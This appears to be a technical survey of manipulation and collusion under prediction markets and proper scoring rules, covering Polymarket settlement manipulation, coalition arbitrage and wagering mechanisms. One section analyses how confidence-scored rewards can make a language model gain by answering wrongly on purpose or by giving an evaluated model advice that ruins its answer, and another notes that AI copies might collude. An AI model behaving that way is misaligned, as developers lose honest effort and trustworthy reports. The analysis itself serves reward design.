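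The model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, and Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to later research to measure how much manipulation occurs. The model also leaves out employees' ordinary reasons to do their jobs. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) adds these reasons to a model of two employees who choose between high and low effort and trade under the quadratic rule. If the strength of their preference for one level of effort over the other is within a certain range, both employees report honestly and work exactly as they would have without the market, whether they prefer to work hard or to loaf. If they have no preference between the two levels, the market can affect how hard they work, and they may not report honestly.

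Influence is most direct when traders vote on the outcome. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, give the example of students who bet on course ratings they help decide. In their model, Alice and Bob each have private information about a course. Alice trades once, then Bob trades once, and then both vote for a rating of 0 or 1. The market pays according to the average vote, which is 0, 0.5 or 1.

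Suppose the market uses the quadratic rule and starts at 0.5. Alice moves the price to 0.75, which commits her to vote 1 because she now earns more from a higher average vote. Bob can also vote 1 and move the price to 1, which earns him (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Or he can vote 0, which makes the average 0.5, and move the price back to 0.5, which earns him the same amount. In equilibrium he votes with Alice, and she earns 0.1875, three quarters of their total profit. If she had moved the price to 0.9, Bob would have earned 0.16 by voting against her and only 0.01 by voting with her. Under the logarithmic rule, she can move the price as far as 0.8, and her share of the profit is 68%.

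The final price then predicts the average vote perfectly, but the vote is weak evidence about the course. Bob votes the same way as Alice whatever he thinks of the course, and Alice votes the way she expects Bob's information to lean.

The result changes if Bob is unlikely to trade, because Chakraborty and Das assume that he votes honestly when he doesn't trade. Alice then has to forecast what he really thinks, and her price becomes an honest estimate of the average vote. But Bob has to be very unlikely to trade. Under the quadratic rule, his chance of trading must be below about 5% if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that his information is favourable.

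### Excluding people with influence

Exchanges such as Kalshi try to prevent this kind of manipulation by forbidding people to trade on events they can influence. Under such a rule, the Louisiana football coach couldn't bet on his own team's games, but the insurer that covered his bonuses could. US law also requires regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, which limits the questions they can ask.

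Exclusion costs the principal much less than paying every trader a bonus for success, but it also shuts out some of the best-informed people. Chakraborty and Das point out that traders sometimes know more than others because they can influence the outcome. A software company that bars its engineers from the market on its release date loses much of what it wanted to learn. It could instead let them buy shares in an on-time release but not sell short, which would remove the market's reward for sabotage. The market price would then reflect less information from engineers who expect a delay.

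These rules are also hard to enforce. Someone with influence can trade through a friend, or on an exchange that doesn't check its customers' identities. Partial enforcement may not be enough, since in the model of Alice and Bob, even a 10% chance that Bob trades can lead Alice to bet on his cooperation.

### The last seconds of a Bitcoin contract

Excluding insiders does not help when anyone with enough money can move the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. The contract launched on February 12, 2026, and a new one opens every fiveminutes, day and night. At first, each contract settled on two single readings of a price that Chainlink, a data service, calculated from many exchanges. Over periods this short, that price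 usually stayed within a few hundredths of a percent of the price on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange. A large enough purchase on Binance could therefore raise the final Chainlink reading to or above the first.

Suppose a trader holds 20,000 "up" contracts, and with a few seconds left Bitcoin is 0.02% below its starting price. The trader buys $1 million of Bitcoin, enough to push the price above where it started, and sells it after the contracts settle. If buying and selling the Bitcoin loses 0.1%, the trader spends $1,000 to win $20,000. The purchase would be pointless if Bitcoin were already above its starting price or too far below it. But close finishes were common. Bitcoin finished within 0.066% of its starting price in half of the five-minute periods, and within 0.029% in a quarter of them.

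In Dai and colleagues' model, ordinary traders can lose even if they never trade with a manipulator. Bitcoin dealers learn that a late purchase may be an attempt to push up the price rather than a response to news, so they raise their prices less after one. Genuine late buying then lifts the price less, and some "up" contracts that would have won now lose. In one example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays off only 47% of the time. The Bitcoin market appears more liquid because late buyers get better prices, but its closing price reveals less about what Bitcoin is worth.

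The main sample covers 16,073 of the five-minute contracts, from the launch to April 8, 2026. During the median contract, users traded about 105,000 shares on Polymarket, each worth up to $1, and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Dai and colleagues found bursts of one-sided trading on Binance in the final seconds before settlement. These trades moved the price, but it reversed within seconds, whereas a response to real news would normally have lasted. The bursts were concentrated in contracts whose result was still in doubt, as the model predicts, but some overturned results that the market had treated as nearly certain.

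Dai and colleagues find that a small group of Polymarket accounts made large profits from manipulation, mostly at the expense of retail traders. They identified these accounts by their profits and had no direct evidence of intent, so the group may include some traders who were merely skilled or lucky. Some of the late trading could also have come from market makers hedging their Polymarket positions, but Dai and colleagues conclude that hedging can't explain all of it.

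The best evidence comes from a change in the settlement rule. On August 7, 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contracts on average prices over 30 seconds, and a week later it extended the averaging period to 60 seconds. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days after the extension. Under the 60-second average, last-second trading no longer caused Bitcoin price moves that then reversed, no longer changed which side won, and no longer made money for the manipulators.

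Averaging is effective because a push that lasts for two of the 60 seconds has to be 30 times as large as one that lasts for all 60 to move the average by the same amount. A manipulator could instead hold the price up for the whole minute, but other traders would then have time to sell. CME Group, a large US futures exchange, already uses averages over 30 or 60 seconds for its hourly contracts.

The pattern was also largely absent from Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts. Dai and colleagues explain that the price has more time to move away from its starting point, so a push is less likely to decide the result. This is probably only part of the reason, because if price changes are random, a typical move over fifteen minutes is about 1.7 times as large as one over five, which makes very close finishes only about 42% rarer. The August comparison is more convincing because it follows the same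 contract under two rules.

### A model that chooses the answer it predicts

A language model that answers a question and states its confidence is in a similar position to the engineer, because it chooses the answer as well as the confidence. The reward for correctness that Damani and colleagues added to the Brier score works much like the software company's bonus for an on-time release.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times the squared error of the stated confidence. The weight λ determines how much the confidence matters. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the model does best to state p, and its expected reward is

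p − λp(1 − p).

As p increases, the expected score changes at a rate of 1 − λ + 2λp. If λ is at most 1, this rate is positive for every p above 0, so the more accurate of two answers always has the higher expected score. If λ is greater than 1, the rate is negative when p is small. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0, which is better than the expected score of an honest attempt whenever p is below 1 − 1/λ. That threshold is 0.2 when λ is 1.25 and 0.5 when λ is 2.

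The table gives the expected reward for an honestly stated confidence. The last column replaces the squared error with the logarithmic score.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier, λ = 0.5 | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 2 | Logarithmic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
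| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues used a weight of 1, the largest that never rewards a worse answer. With that weight, the expected reward is p², as it is for the engineer who buys shares in an on-time release. The doubled weight that Tan and colleagues tried has a threshold of one half, which is consistent with the large drop in accuracy they found on hard questions.

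Even a weight of 1 gives the model little reason to try hard on difficult questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 when the developer rewards correctness alone. If the developer also subtracts 0.02 for a long chain of reasoning, the model earns more by giving up immediately. With a weight of 0.5, the attempt adds 0.055, so it is worthwhile again. The model still does best by stating its true chance of being correct, but the lower weight halves the penalty for misstating it.

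Under the logarithmic score, no positive weight is completely safe. The expected reward changes by 1 + λ ln(p/(1 − p)) per unit of p, which falls without limit as p approaches 0. When the chance of success is small enough, an answer that is certain to be wrong therefore earns more than an honest attempt. With a weight of 1, this is true for any chance below about 0.65. The threshold falls to 0.31 with a weight of 0.5 and to about 1 in 8,000 with a weight of 0.1, so a small weight makes the problem negligible in practice. The developer can also limit the score by disallowing stated confidence below 1%. A more accurate answer then always earns more if the weight is at most 0.22.

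Even an evaluator that grades another model's answer can influence the result if developers ask it for feedback, let the other model revise the answer, and then score the evaluator's confidence in the revised version. Under the Brier score alone, an evaluator that expects its best advice to produce a correct answer half the time scores 0.75 on average, but it could score 1 by giving advice sure to ruin the answer. If the developer adds a reward of 1 for a correct revision, the good advice gets 1.25 on average and the bad advice still gets 1.

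## Collusion between scored reporters

Forecasters who agree to split their winnings have a stake in one another's scores. If the operator scores them separately and each chooses their own report, that stake gives them no reason to misreport. But if they disagree about the event and choose their reports together, they can earn more in total than they would by reporting honestly, whatever the outcome.

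### Shares, agreements and transfers

Suppose Carol believes an event has a probability of 0.2, Dan believes 0.8, and the operator pays each of them according to a Brier score. They could take shares in each other's scores, agree on what to report, or pass money between themselves once they know the outcome.

If they only swap shares, so that each receives half of both scores, Carol's report affects only her own score, and she still does best by reporting 0.2. But a misreport now lowers her expected payoff by half as much, so any other reason she has to misreport is more likely to outweigh the loss.

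If the reporters only agree on what to report, neither benefits. For example, if both report 0.5, each earns 0.75 for certain, but each would expect to earn 0.84 by reporting honestly.

Both reporters are better off if they agree on what to report and on a transfer between them. When both report 0.5, their total payment rises from 1.32 to 1.50 in either outcome. The one whose own forecast was closer to the outcome then receives 0.30 from the other.

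| | Carol | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, event happens | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Honest reports, event does not happen | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Both report 0.5, before the transfer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| After the transfer, event happens | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| After the transfer, event does not happen | 1.05 | 0.45 | 1.50 |

Carol and Dan each end up with exactly 0.09 more than they would have earned by reporting honestly. The transfer is in effect a bet of 0.30 at even odds between them. They could have made that bet without misreporting, but it would only have moved money from one to the other. The extra 0.18 they gain together by misreporting comes from the operator.

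Carol agrees to this even though she thinks 0.5 is a bad forecast, because she thinks Dan's forecast is worse. She expects the agreement to lower her own score by 0.09 and raise his by 0.27.

A group of reporters who choose their reports together and can divide their total payment is a *coalition*. A joint misreport that never lowers the coalition's total and raises it under at least one outcome is *coalition arbitrage*. (Wagering mechanisms can also allow a single bettor to lock in a profit alone, which is a different problem.)

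The scoring rule still gives each member a reason to cheat the coalition. If Dan reports 0.5 and the transfer is fixed, Carol expects to gain 0.09 by secretly reporting 0.2. So a coalition needs a way to enforce its agreement, such as a contract that depends on the reports or one person who submits them all. Members who reason identically, as copies of one AI model may, might not need to communicate.

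### Why every strictly proper scoring rule allows it

Simon French described this kind of collusion in 1985. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, illustrate it with three people who put the probability of rain at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If they report honestly, they earn a total of $1.84 if it rains and $2.44 if it does not. If all three report their average, 0.4, they earn a total of $1.92 or $2.52, 8 cents more either way.

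Under the Brier score, the gain from reporting the average belief q is

(p₁ − q)² + (p₂ − q)² + … + (p_c − q)²,

where c is the number of members. This measures how widely their beliefs are spread, so members who agree gain nothing. As Chun and Shachter (2011) point out in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, people who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as people who believe 0.4 and 0.6, because their disagreement is three times as large. The common report doesn't have to be the exact average. Carol and Dan gain in both outcomes from any common report between about 0.42 and 0.58.

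French's result applies to concave scoring rules, for which an average of several reports always scores at least as well as those reports do on average. Chun and Shachter extended it to every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event. Their proof uses the tangents to G. The heights at 0 and 1 of the tangent at any report are the payments for that report in the two outcomes, so the line midway between the tangents at Carol's and Dan's beliefs gives their average honest payments. Somewhere between the two beliefs there is a point q where G has the same slope as this midway line. Both tangents lie below G at q, so the midway line does too. The tangent at q touches G there and is parallel to the midway line, so it is higher by the same amount everywhere, including at 0 and 1. If Carol and Dan both report q, they therefore earn more in total than by reporting honestly, whichever outcome occurs.

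For Carol and Dan, the midway line is flat at a height of 0.66, and the tangent at 0.5 is flat at 0.75. The difference of 0.09 is the gain per person.

With other scoring rules, q may differ from the average belief. Under the logarithmic rule, q comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds, so people who believe 0.5 and 0.9, with odds of 1 and 9, should both report odds of 3, or 0.75. Chun and Shachter give an example with the spherical rule, a less common proper rule that isn't concave, in which two people believe 0.1 and 0.4. If both report the average, 0.25, and the event happens, they earn less together than they would have with honest reports, but if both report 0.275, they earn more whether or not it happens.

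Chun and Shachter note that auctions have a similar weakness. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder acting alone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But bidders who cooperate can do better by holding down the price.

### Middlemen and the operator's losses

Some members of a coalition might not know they belong to one. Chun and Shachter imagine a website that collects forecasts and promises to pay each user what the operator would have paid. The website submits the same report for everyone and keeps the surplus. If fifty users believe 0.4 and fifty believe 0.6, and the operator pays $100 times the Brier score, the website makes a sure profit of $100 by submitting a hundred reports of 0.5. Making this profit requires no knowledge of the event. The users have no reason to lie, because the website pays them a proper score.

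Data from an online contest suggest that this profit could be large. In *ProbabilitySports*, thousands of people forecast American football games under the quadratic rule. According to *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a blog post on the results, the average player in 2004 scored far below zero, but random groups of three or more scored above zero. A middleman who submitted a group's combined forecast on behalf of each member would have collected the difference.

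A coalition that divides its own surplus can have more trouble getting the truth from its members. Suppose Carol and Dan tell each other their beliefs, report the average, and each take their honest score plus half the surplus. If Dan knows Carol will say 0.2, he does best by telling her he is certain. That lowers the score he is credited with by 0.04 on average, but it raises his half of the surplus from 0.09 to 0.16. Chun and Shachter find that members are honest with each other if each expects the others' average belief to equal their own. Dan then has no reason to exaggerate, because he doesn't know in which direction Carol will differ from him.

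When the operator pays each reporter a separate score, it loses money to a coalition, but it may care more about the information it loses. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of a government that pays several teams to forecast the weather so that it can hire the best one. If the teams all report their average, they earn identical scores and the government can't tell which is best. In another example, the US Federal Reserve asks several economists about growth so that it can investigate any serious disagreement. If they collude, it sees a consensus that doesn't exist and may be more confident than it should be.

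Collusion also prevents the operator from applying its own weights to the honest reports. If it trusts Dan three times as much as Carol, it would combine Carol's honest report of 0.2 and Dan's of 0.8 into 0.65, but it receives two reports of 0.5. Chun and Shachter identify one case in which collusion does not harm the forecast. If the operator uses the quadratic rule and wants only the average, with the same weights as the coalition, it gets the same number with or without collusion.

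Collusion is hard to recognise from the reports. Freeman and colleagues note that the Good Judgment Project put forecasters in small groups to discuss questions before they reported. Such discussion can improve forecasts by spreading information, but it also lets people collude, and their reports may converge in either case. Even an operator who knows about the collusion can't work out the original beliefs. Three people who believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 can gain by all reporting the same value, anywhere from 0.546 to 0.637, or by reporting many combinations of different values.

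### Scores measured against the group

An operator with a fixed budget can pay reporters for doing better than one another. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each reporter their own score minus the average score of the others. Apart from scale, this is the same as subtracting the average score of the whole group. The payments always add up to zero, so a coalition can't take money from the operator, but it can take money from the other reporters.

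With n reporters, the group average includes 1/n of each reporter's own score, so that score has a weight of (n − 1)/n in the reporter's payment, or 0.9 when there are ten reporters. Suppose c of them pool their payments. Raising one member's score by 1 raises that member's payment by (n − 1)/n but lowers the payment of each of the other c − 1 members by 1/n, so the pool gains only (n − c)/n. If eight of the ten reporters pool their payments, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

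Honesty is still best for a member who chooses a report alone, since the weight is positive, but the incentive is weak. Suppose the scores are multiplied by 100, and a pool gains 20 for each unit by which one of its members raises a report. The bias formula for reporters who care how their forecast is used is g/(2k), and here g is 20. The bias is 0.11 for someone who isn't sharing payments, for whom k is 90, and 0.50 for the pool of eight, for which k is 20.

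A pool can also coordinate its reports, and its gain shrinks by the same factor of (n − c)/n. The table assumes that half of the pool's members believe 0.2, the other half believe 0.8, and they all report 0.5.

| Members of the pool, out of ten | Weight on a member's own score | Gain to the pool | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.216 | 0.036 |
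| 8 | 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coalition's gain comes from the reporters outside it, so a coalition that includes everyone has nothing to gain. Chun and Shachter show that in a large population the total gain is highest when half the reporters belong to the coalition, whereas under separate scores a coalition gains most by including everyone. The gain per member is highest in a small coalition, so several small coalitions seem more likely than one that includes half the group. The more outsiders lose, the less reason they have to take part.

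Paying reporters according to the difference in their scores keeps a reporter who acts alone honest, but a prize for the best score does not. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. If both believe the probability is 0.7 and the rival reports 0.7, a report of 0.71 wins whenever the event happens, while an honest report can only tie.

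In a market scoring rule, coalition arbitrage depends on the order of trading. If an outsider trades just before each member, and outsiders don't react to the members, the scores subtracted from the members' payments are fixed, and the members can gain as they would under separate scores. If Dan trades right after Carol, his payment is his score minus hers. Her score then cancels out of their total, which depends only on his report, and no report can score higher than another in both outcomes.

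### Payment rules without a sure joint gain

With only two reporters, the operator can pay each their own score minus the other's. Each reporter acting alone still has an incentive to be honest, and the two payments total zero whatever they report. With more reporters, this approach protects against a coalition of everyone but not against smaller ones, as the table shows. Chun and Shachter asked whether any *contract function*, a payment rule in which each payment may depend on everyone's reports, could be both strictly proper and free of coalition arbitrage, and they thought it unlikely.

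Freeman and colleagues came close. Let R be the sum of all n reports, let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let k be an even number. Their rule pays a reporter who states r

(R − n/2)ᵏ + k(x − r)(R − n/2)ᵏ⁻¹.

If the others' reports are fixed, these payments are tangents to a strictly convex function of r, so the rule is strictly proper. If the reports from outside the coalition are fixed, the coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports. If the operator accepts only reports between ε and 1 − ε, and k is greater than (n + 2)/(2ε), the total rises with that sum if the event happens and falls with it otherwise. A coalition that changes its sum therefore receives less in one of the two outcomes.

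The bounds on reports matter. Suppose k is 2, three reporters give the event a probability of 0, and two others believe its probability is 0.98. If those two both report 0.97 instead of 0.98, each one's payment rises from 0.27 to 0.28 if the event happens and from 1.35 to 1.40 if it does not.

The payments are a serious practical problem, though the limits on reports are not. With five reporters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k has to be at least 36. If all five report 0.9, each receives about 190 billion units if the event happens and loses about a trillion if it does not. The operator can scale all payments down until the largest loss is $100, but five people who report 0.52 then stand to gain or lose less than a trillionth of a cent. The rule also doesn't reward reporters for being more accurate than others. When the average report is below 0.5, whoever reports the higher probability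 earns more whether or not the event happens.

Freeman and colleagues also considered relaxing strict propriety. They prove that if each payment depends only on the reporter's own report, a proper rule is free of coalition arbitrage exactly when it offers at most two different pairs of payments (one payment for each outcome). One such rule pays $1 to everyone whose report is on the right side of 0.5. With three or more pairs, suitable numbers of people at the two extremes can gain as a group in both outcomes by all moving to a middle option. An operator who uses a two-pair rule learns only which side of a threshold each person is on.

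The **median rule** pays everyone the proper score of the median report. A coalition can change the payments only by moving the median, which lowers everyone's payment in one of the outcomes. For a reporter acting alone, honesty is never worse than a misreport, and every misreport is worse than honesty for some combination of the others' reports. But the rule pays accurate and inaccurate reporters the same.

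Freeman and colleagues combine the two by adding a small multiple of the median score to the $1 payment. If the multiple is too large, reporters can collude to earn more whether or not the event happens. Suppose three people believe 1, 1 and 0, and the operator adds the full Brier score of the median. Honest reports earn them $5 in total if the event happens and $1 if it doesn't, while three reports of 0.5 earn $5.25 or $2.25. If the operator adds only a quarter of the median score, honest reports earn $2.75 or $1, and three reports of 0.5 earn $3.56 or $0.56, so colluding earns them less than honesty if the event doesn't happen.

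### A strictly proper rule for any reports

Neyman and Roughgarden answered Chun and Shachter's question in 2021. Let a be the probability that a reporter gave to the outcome that occurred, and let ā be the average of this probability over the other n − 1 reporters. Their version of the quadratic score is s(a) = 1 − 2(1 − a)², which doubles the penalties in the Brier score. Each reporter receives

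s(a) − (n − 1)² s(ā) + αā.

For a yes-or-no event, the constant α must be either negative or at least 4(n − 1)². With m possible outcomes, this minimum becomes 2m(n − 1)². The rule is strictly proper because a reporter's own report affects only s(a).

To see how it blocks coalitions, set α to 0 for the moment. Let e = 1 − a be the reporter's error and E the sum of everyone's errors. The others' errors add up to E − e, so the payment is

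1 − (n − 1)² − 2e² + 2(E − e)² = 1 − (n − 1)² + 2E² − 4Ee.

The factor (n − 1)² makes the two e² terms cancel, so e appears only multiplied by E. A coalition's total payment therefore depends on its members' errors only through their sum. The coalition gains nothing when members move their reports towards each other without changing their average. Such moves produced the surplus under separate scores.

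Changing their average report doesn't give the coalition's members a sure gain either. The coalition's total almost always rises in an outcome when its members give that outcome less probability. So if they lower their average report, they gain when the event happens and lose when it doesn't.

The table shows what happens to three reporters who believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The separate scores use the same doubled penalties.

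| Joint report | Separate scores: event happens | Separate scores: it does not | Neyman–Roughgarden rule, α = 0: event happens | Neyman–Roughgarden rule, α = 0: it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) | 1.76 | 0.56 | −6.12 | −2.52 |
| All report 0.6 | 2.04 | 0.84 | −6.12 | −2.52 |
| All report 0.7 | 2.46 | 0.06 | −7.38 | −0.18 |
| All report 0 | −3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | −9.00 |

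A joint report of 0.6 gains 0.28 under separate scores, whichever outcome occurs, but gains nothing under the new rule. The totals are mostly negative, but the operator can add a fixed amount to every payment without affecting anyone's incentives.

Setting α to 0 leaves one loophole. Suppose the third reporter states a probability of 1, while the other two believe 0.4 and 0.5. If the event happens, the third reporter's error is zero, and the other two total −6 whatever they report. If the event doesn't happen, the two total 1.6 if they report honestly and 6 if they both report 1. By both reporting 1, they risk nothing and may gain 4.4. This can happen whenever all but two reporters give some outcome a probability of 0. With α = −1, the two would lose 0.55 if the event happened, which closes the loophole. An operator who doesn't allow reports of exactly 0 or 1 can leave α at 0.

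Both ranges of α prevent coalition arbitrage, but a negative α also lets the payments serve as a record of who forecast well. In the example with beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, honest reporters receive −3.70, −3.17 and −1.05 if the event happens and α is −1, so the most accurate reporter receives the most. With α = 16, the smallest permitted positive value, they receive 8.20, 7.88 and 6.60, which reverses the order, although the rule is strictly proper in both cases.

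The rule also makes each reporter's payment depend heavily on the other reporters. With ten reporters and α near zero, payments range from about −82 to 82, but a reporter's own report can change their payment by at most 2. If the others' average error rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the reporter gains about 11. Reporters who can talk to one another before they report therefore have much more to gain from misleading the others than from improving their own forecasts. The proof takes the others' reports as given, so it doesn't cover attempts to influence them.

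### Misreports that every member expects to pay

Coalition arbitrage requires a gain that no outcome can turn into a loss. Reporters who would accept some risk have more ways to collude. A contract function allows *expected arbitrage* if some joint misreport raises a coalition's expected total according to at least one member's belief and lowers it according to no member's.

In the last row of the table, all three reporters say that the event is impossible. Their total rises by 15.12 if it happens and falls by 6.48 if it does not, so anyone who thinks its probability is above 0.3 expects the coalition to gain. All three reporters think so, including the one who believes 0.9. In an example from Neyman's thesis, every expert is certain that the event will happen. Three such experts would each expect to receive about −3 for saying so, but about 3 for reporting that it can't happen.

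Neyman also proves that when every member expects the coalition's total to rise, the members can divide that total so that each expects to gain. Each takes what they would have received from honest reports, plus an equal share of the change in the total. Each member still has a reason to break the agreement and report honestly, so the coalition again needs a way to enforce it.

Neyman left open whether any strictly proper rule prevents expected arbitrage. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes to match reporters at random after they have reported and pay each of them their own score minus their partner's. The payments to each pair cancel, so two partners can't gain together. But this only stops colluders who are matched with each other. Suppose Carol and Dan are two of four reporters and both report 0.5. One time in three they are matched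 with each other and their payments cancel. Otherwise each is matched with an outsider, and together they earn 0.18 more than they would by reporting honestly. They never do worse than with honest reports, and averaged over the draws they gain 0.12 whatever the outcome. Averaged over the draws, random matching is a rescaled version of scoring against the group average.

Edwards also proposes a ring, in which the operator arranges the reporters in a random circle and subtracts from each one's score the score of the person before them. Carol and Dan would lose under some orders, but their average gain is again 0.12, so neither mechanism settles Neyman's question.

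An operator who gives up strict propriety can prevent expected arbitrage with the median rule. To raise the median, a coalition needs at least one member whose belief is at or below it to report above it. That member expects to earn less from the higher median and so has no reason to agree. The same argument applies to lowering it. But someone whose belief is far from the median has little reason to report it precisely, because any report on the same side of the median earns the same payment.

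### Coalitions with a common outside stake

All of these rules compare only payments from the operator, but a coalition that also gains from the forecast itself will count both gains. If the three reporters in the table all report 0.7, their total under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule falls by 1.26 if the event happens and rises by 2.34 if it does not. Suppose they also own a business that earns 1.5 more if the average forecast reaches 0.7. They then gain 0.24 overall if the event happens and 3.84 if it does not, so the misreport is profitable either way.

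The operator can multiply the payments by ten, so that the same misreport loses 11.1 overall if the event happens. But if the business earned 15 more, the misreport would again be sure to profit. For any rule with limited payments, a large enough stake outweighs the biggest difference the reports could make to the coalition's total, so its members report whatever serves the stake. An operator who knows what the members gain from the stake can deduct it from their payments, as in Boutilier's compensation rule, but has to count the gains of everyone in the coalition. If the operator deducts only Carol's gain from her payment, she can still misreport for Dan's benefit and take a share of what he earns.

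Scoring against the group average is the most vulnerable to a stake that all reporters share. If all ten reporters collude, their scores add up to zero whatever they report, so even a tiny outside gain is enough to determine the forecast.

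## Wagering mechanisms

Most of the payment rules described so far need a sponsor. In a *wagering mechanism*, each participant instead submits a report and a stake of money. Once the outcome is known, the operator redistributes the stakes from less accurate participants to more accurate ones, and so can collect forecasts without a budget.

The stakes can also serve as weights. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform where a client, such as a wind-power producer, offers to pay for improvements on its own forecast. Forecasters each submit a report and a wager, and the platform combines the reports using the wagers as weights. If Dan stakes three times as much as Carol, his report counts three times as much as hers. The client doesn't have to judge who knows more, but the quality of the weights depends on the forecasters' reasons for staking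 what they do.

Traders can also fund a prediction market with their own money. But in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) point out that an informed trader may not have enough money to move the price to the probability they believe is right, and that a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. They propose asking everyone for a probability at the same time.

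### The weighted-score mechanism

In their *weighted-score mechanism*, each bettor states a probability and stakes an amount m. A strictly proper rule with scores between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, gives each report a score s. The bettor's profit or loss is

m × (s − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score of all the money staked, so a bettor who stakes $3 counts three times as much in it as one who stakes $1. If Carol and Dan each stake 1 on reports of 0.2 and 0.8 and the event happens, they score 0.36 and 0.96, and the average is 0.66. Carol loses 0.30 and Dan gains 0.30. If the event doesn't happen, Carol gains 0.30 at Dan's expense. Each expects to gain 0.18 by their own belief.

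The gains and losses always add up to zero, a property called *budget balance*. A risk-neutral bettor with a fixed stake m does best by reporting honestly. If M is the total staked, the bettor's profit depends on their own score with weight m(1 − m/M), which is positive as long as somebody else has staked something. Nobody can lose more than they stake, because all scores lie between 0 and 1.

Bettors also gain nothing by splitting into several identities. If Dan divides his dollar between two accounts that both report 0.8, each half-dollar earns what it would have earned in a single account. Splitting can raise a person's total payment if there are no stakes and each person receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Under this rule, if a third person, Erin, reports 0.5 and the event happens, Dan receives 0.405. If he enters twice, each entry receives 0.27, for a total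 of 0.54.

Lambert and colleagues prove that only mechanisms of this form combine honesty, budget balance, protection against splitting, equal treatment of all bettors and *normality*. Normality means that if a bettor raises their own expected profit by changing their report, nobody else's expected profit rises. These properties also prevent anyone from more than doubling their money.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that the Brier version is equivalent to a set of bets between pairs of bettors. Each pair bets at a price halfway between their reports, and the more they disagree, the larger the bet. Carol and Dan in effect trade 0.6 of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, at 50 cents per contract.

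### Bettors who do not learn from one another

Carol expects to profit only because she doesn't consider what Dan might know. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem shows that, under certain conditions, rational people who start from the same beliefs won't bet against one another. Designers of wagering mechanisms therefore usually assume *immutable beliefs*, meaning that bettors would keep their beliefs even if they saw everyone else's reports. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues defend this assumption as the more realistic of two extremes, since people on trading and betting sites disagree all the time.

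Without this assumption, honesty may not be quite optimal. The weight on a bettor's score depends on how much the others stake, which may be related to the outcome. Suppose a bettor stakes 1, believes the probability is 0.7, and expects better-informed people to stake 9 in total if the event is going to happen and 4 if it isn't. The bettor's score then has a weight of 0.9 if the event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't. The best odds to report are 2.33 × 0.9/0.8, or 2.63, a probability of 0.72. If the others stake ten times as much, the best report is 0.703. The 2014 paper finds that this bias disappears as each bettor's share of the total stake approaches zero.

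### A sure profit for one bettor

In 2014, Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed that the weighted-score mechanism allows *single-bettor arbitrage*, in which one bettor profits whatever the outcome. Suppose Carol, Dan and Erin each stake 1 and report 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Erin scores 0.75 and the average score is 0.69 either way, so she gains 0.06. This is equivalent to buying 0.2 of a contract from Carol at 35 cents and selling 0.2 of a contract to Dan at 65 cents. Any report between about 0.42 and 0.58 guarantees her a profit.

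This doesn't make dishonesty optimal. If Erin believed the probability was 0.9, she would expect to gain 0.17 by reporting it. She also can't see the other reports before she bets. But someone who knows nothing about the event can take money from people who do know something by correctly guessing that opinion is evenly split.

Chen, Devanur and colleagues remove the sure profit by having the operator combine the others' reports into one probability and subtract the score of that probability, rather than the average of the others' scores. For Erin, the others' reports of 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.5, which is also her own report, so she now earns nothing. For Dan, the others' reports average to 0.35. No report can score higher than another in both outcomes, so nobody can be sure of a profit.

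| Rule and outcome | Carol (0.2) | Dan (0.8) | Erin (0.5) | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, event happens | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Weighted score, it does not | 0.27 | −0.33 | 0.06 | 0 |
| No arbitrage, event happens | −0.345 | 0.255 | 0 | 0.09 |
| No arbitrage, it does not | 0.255 | −0.345 | 0 | 0.09 |

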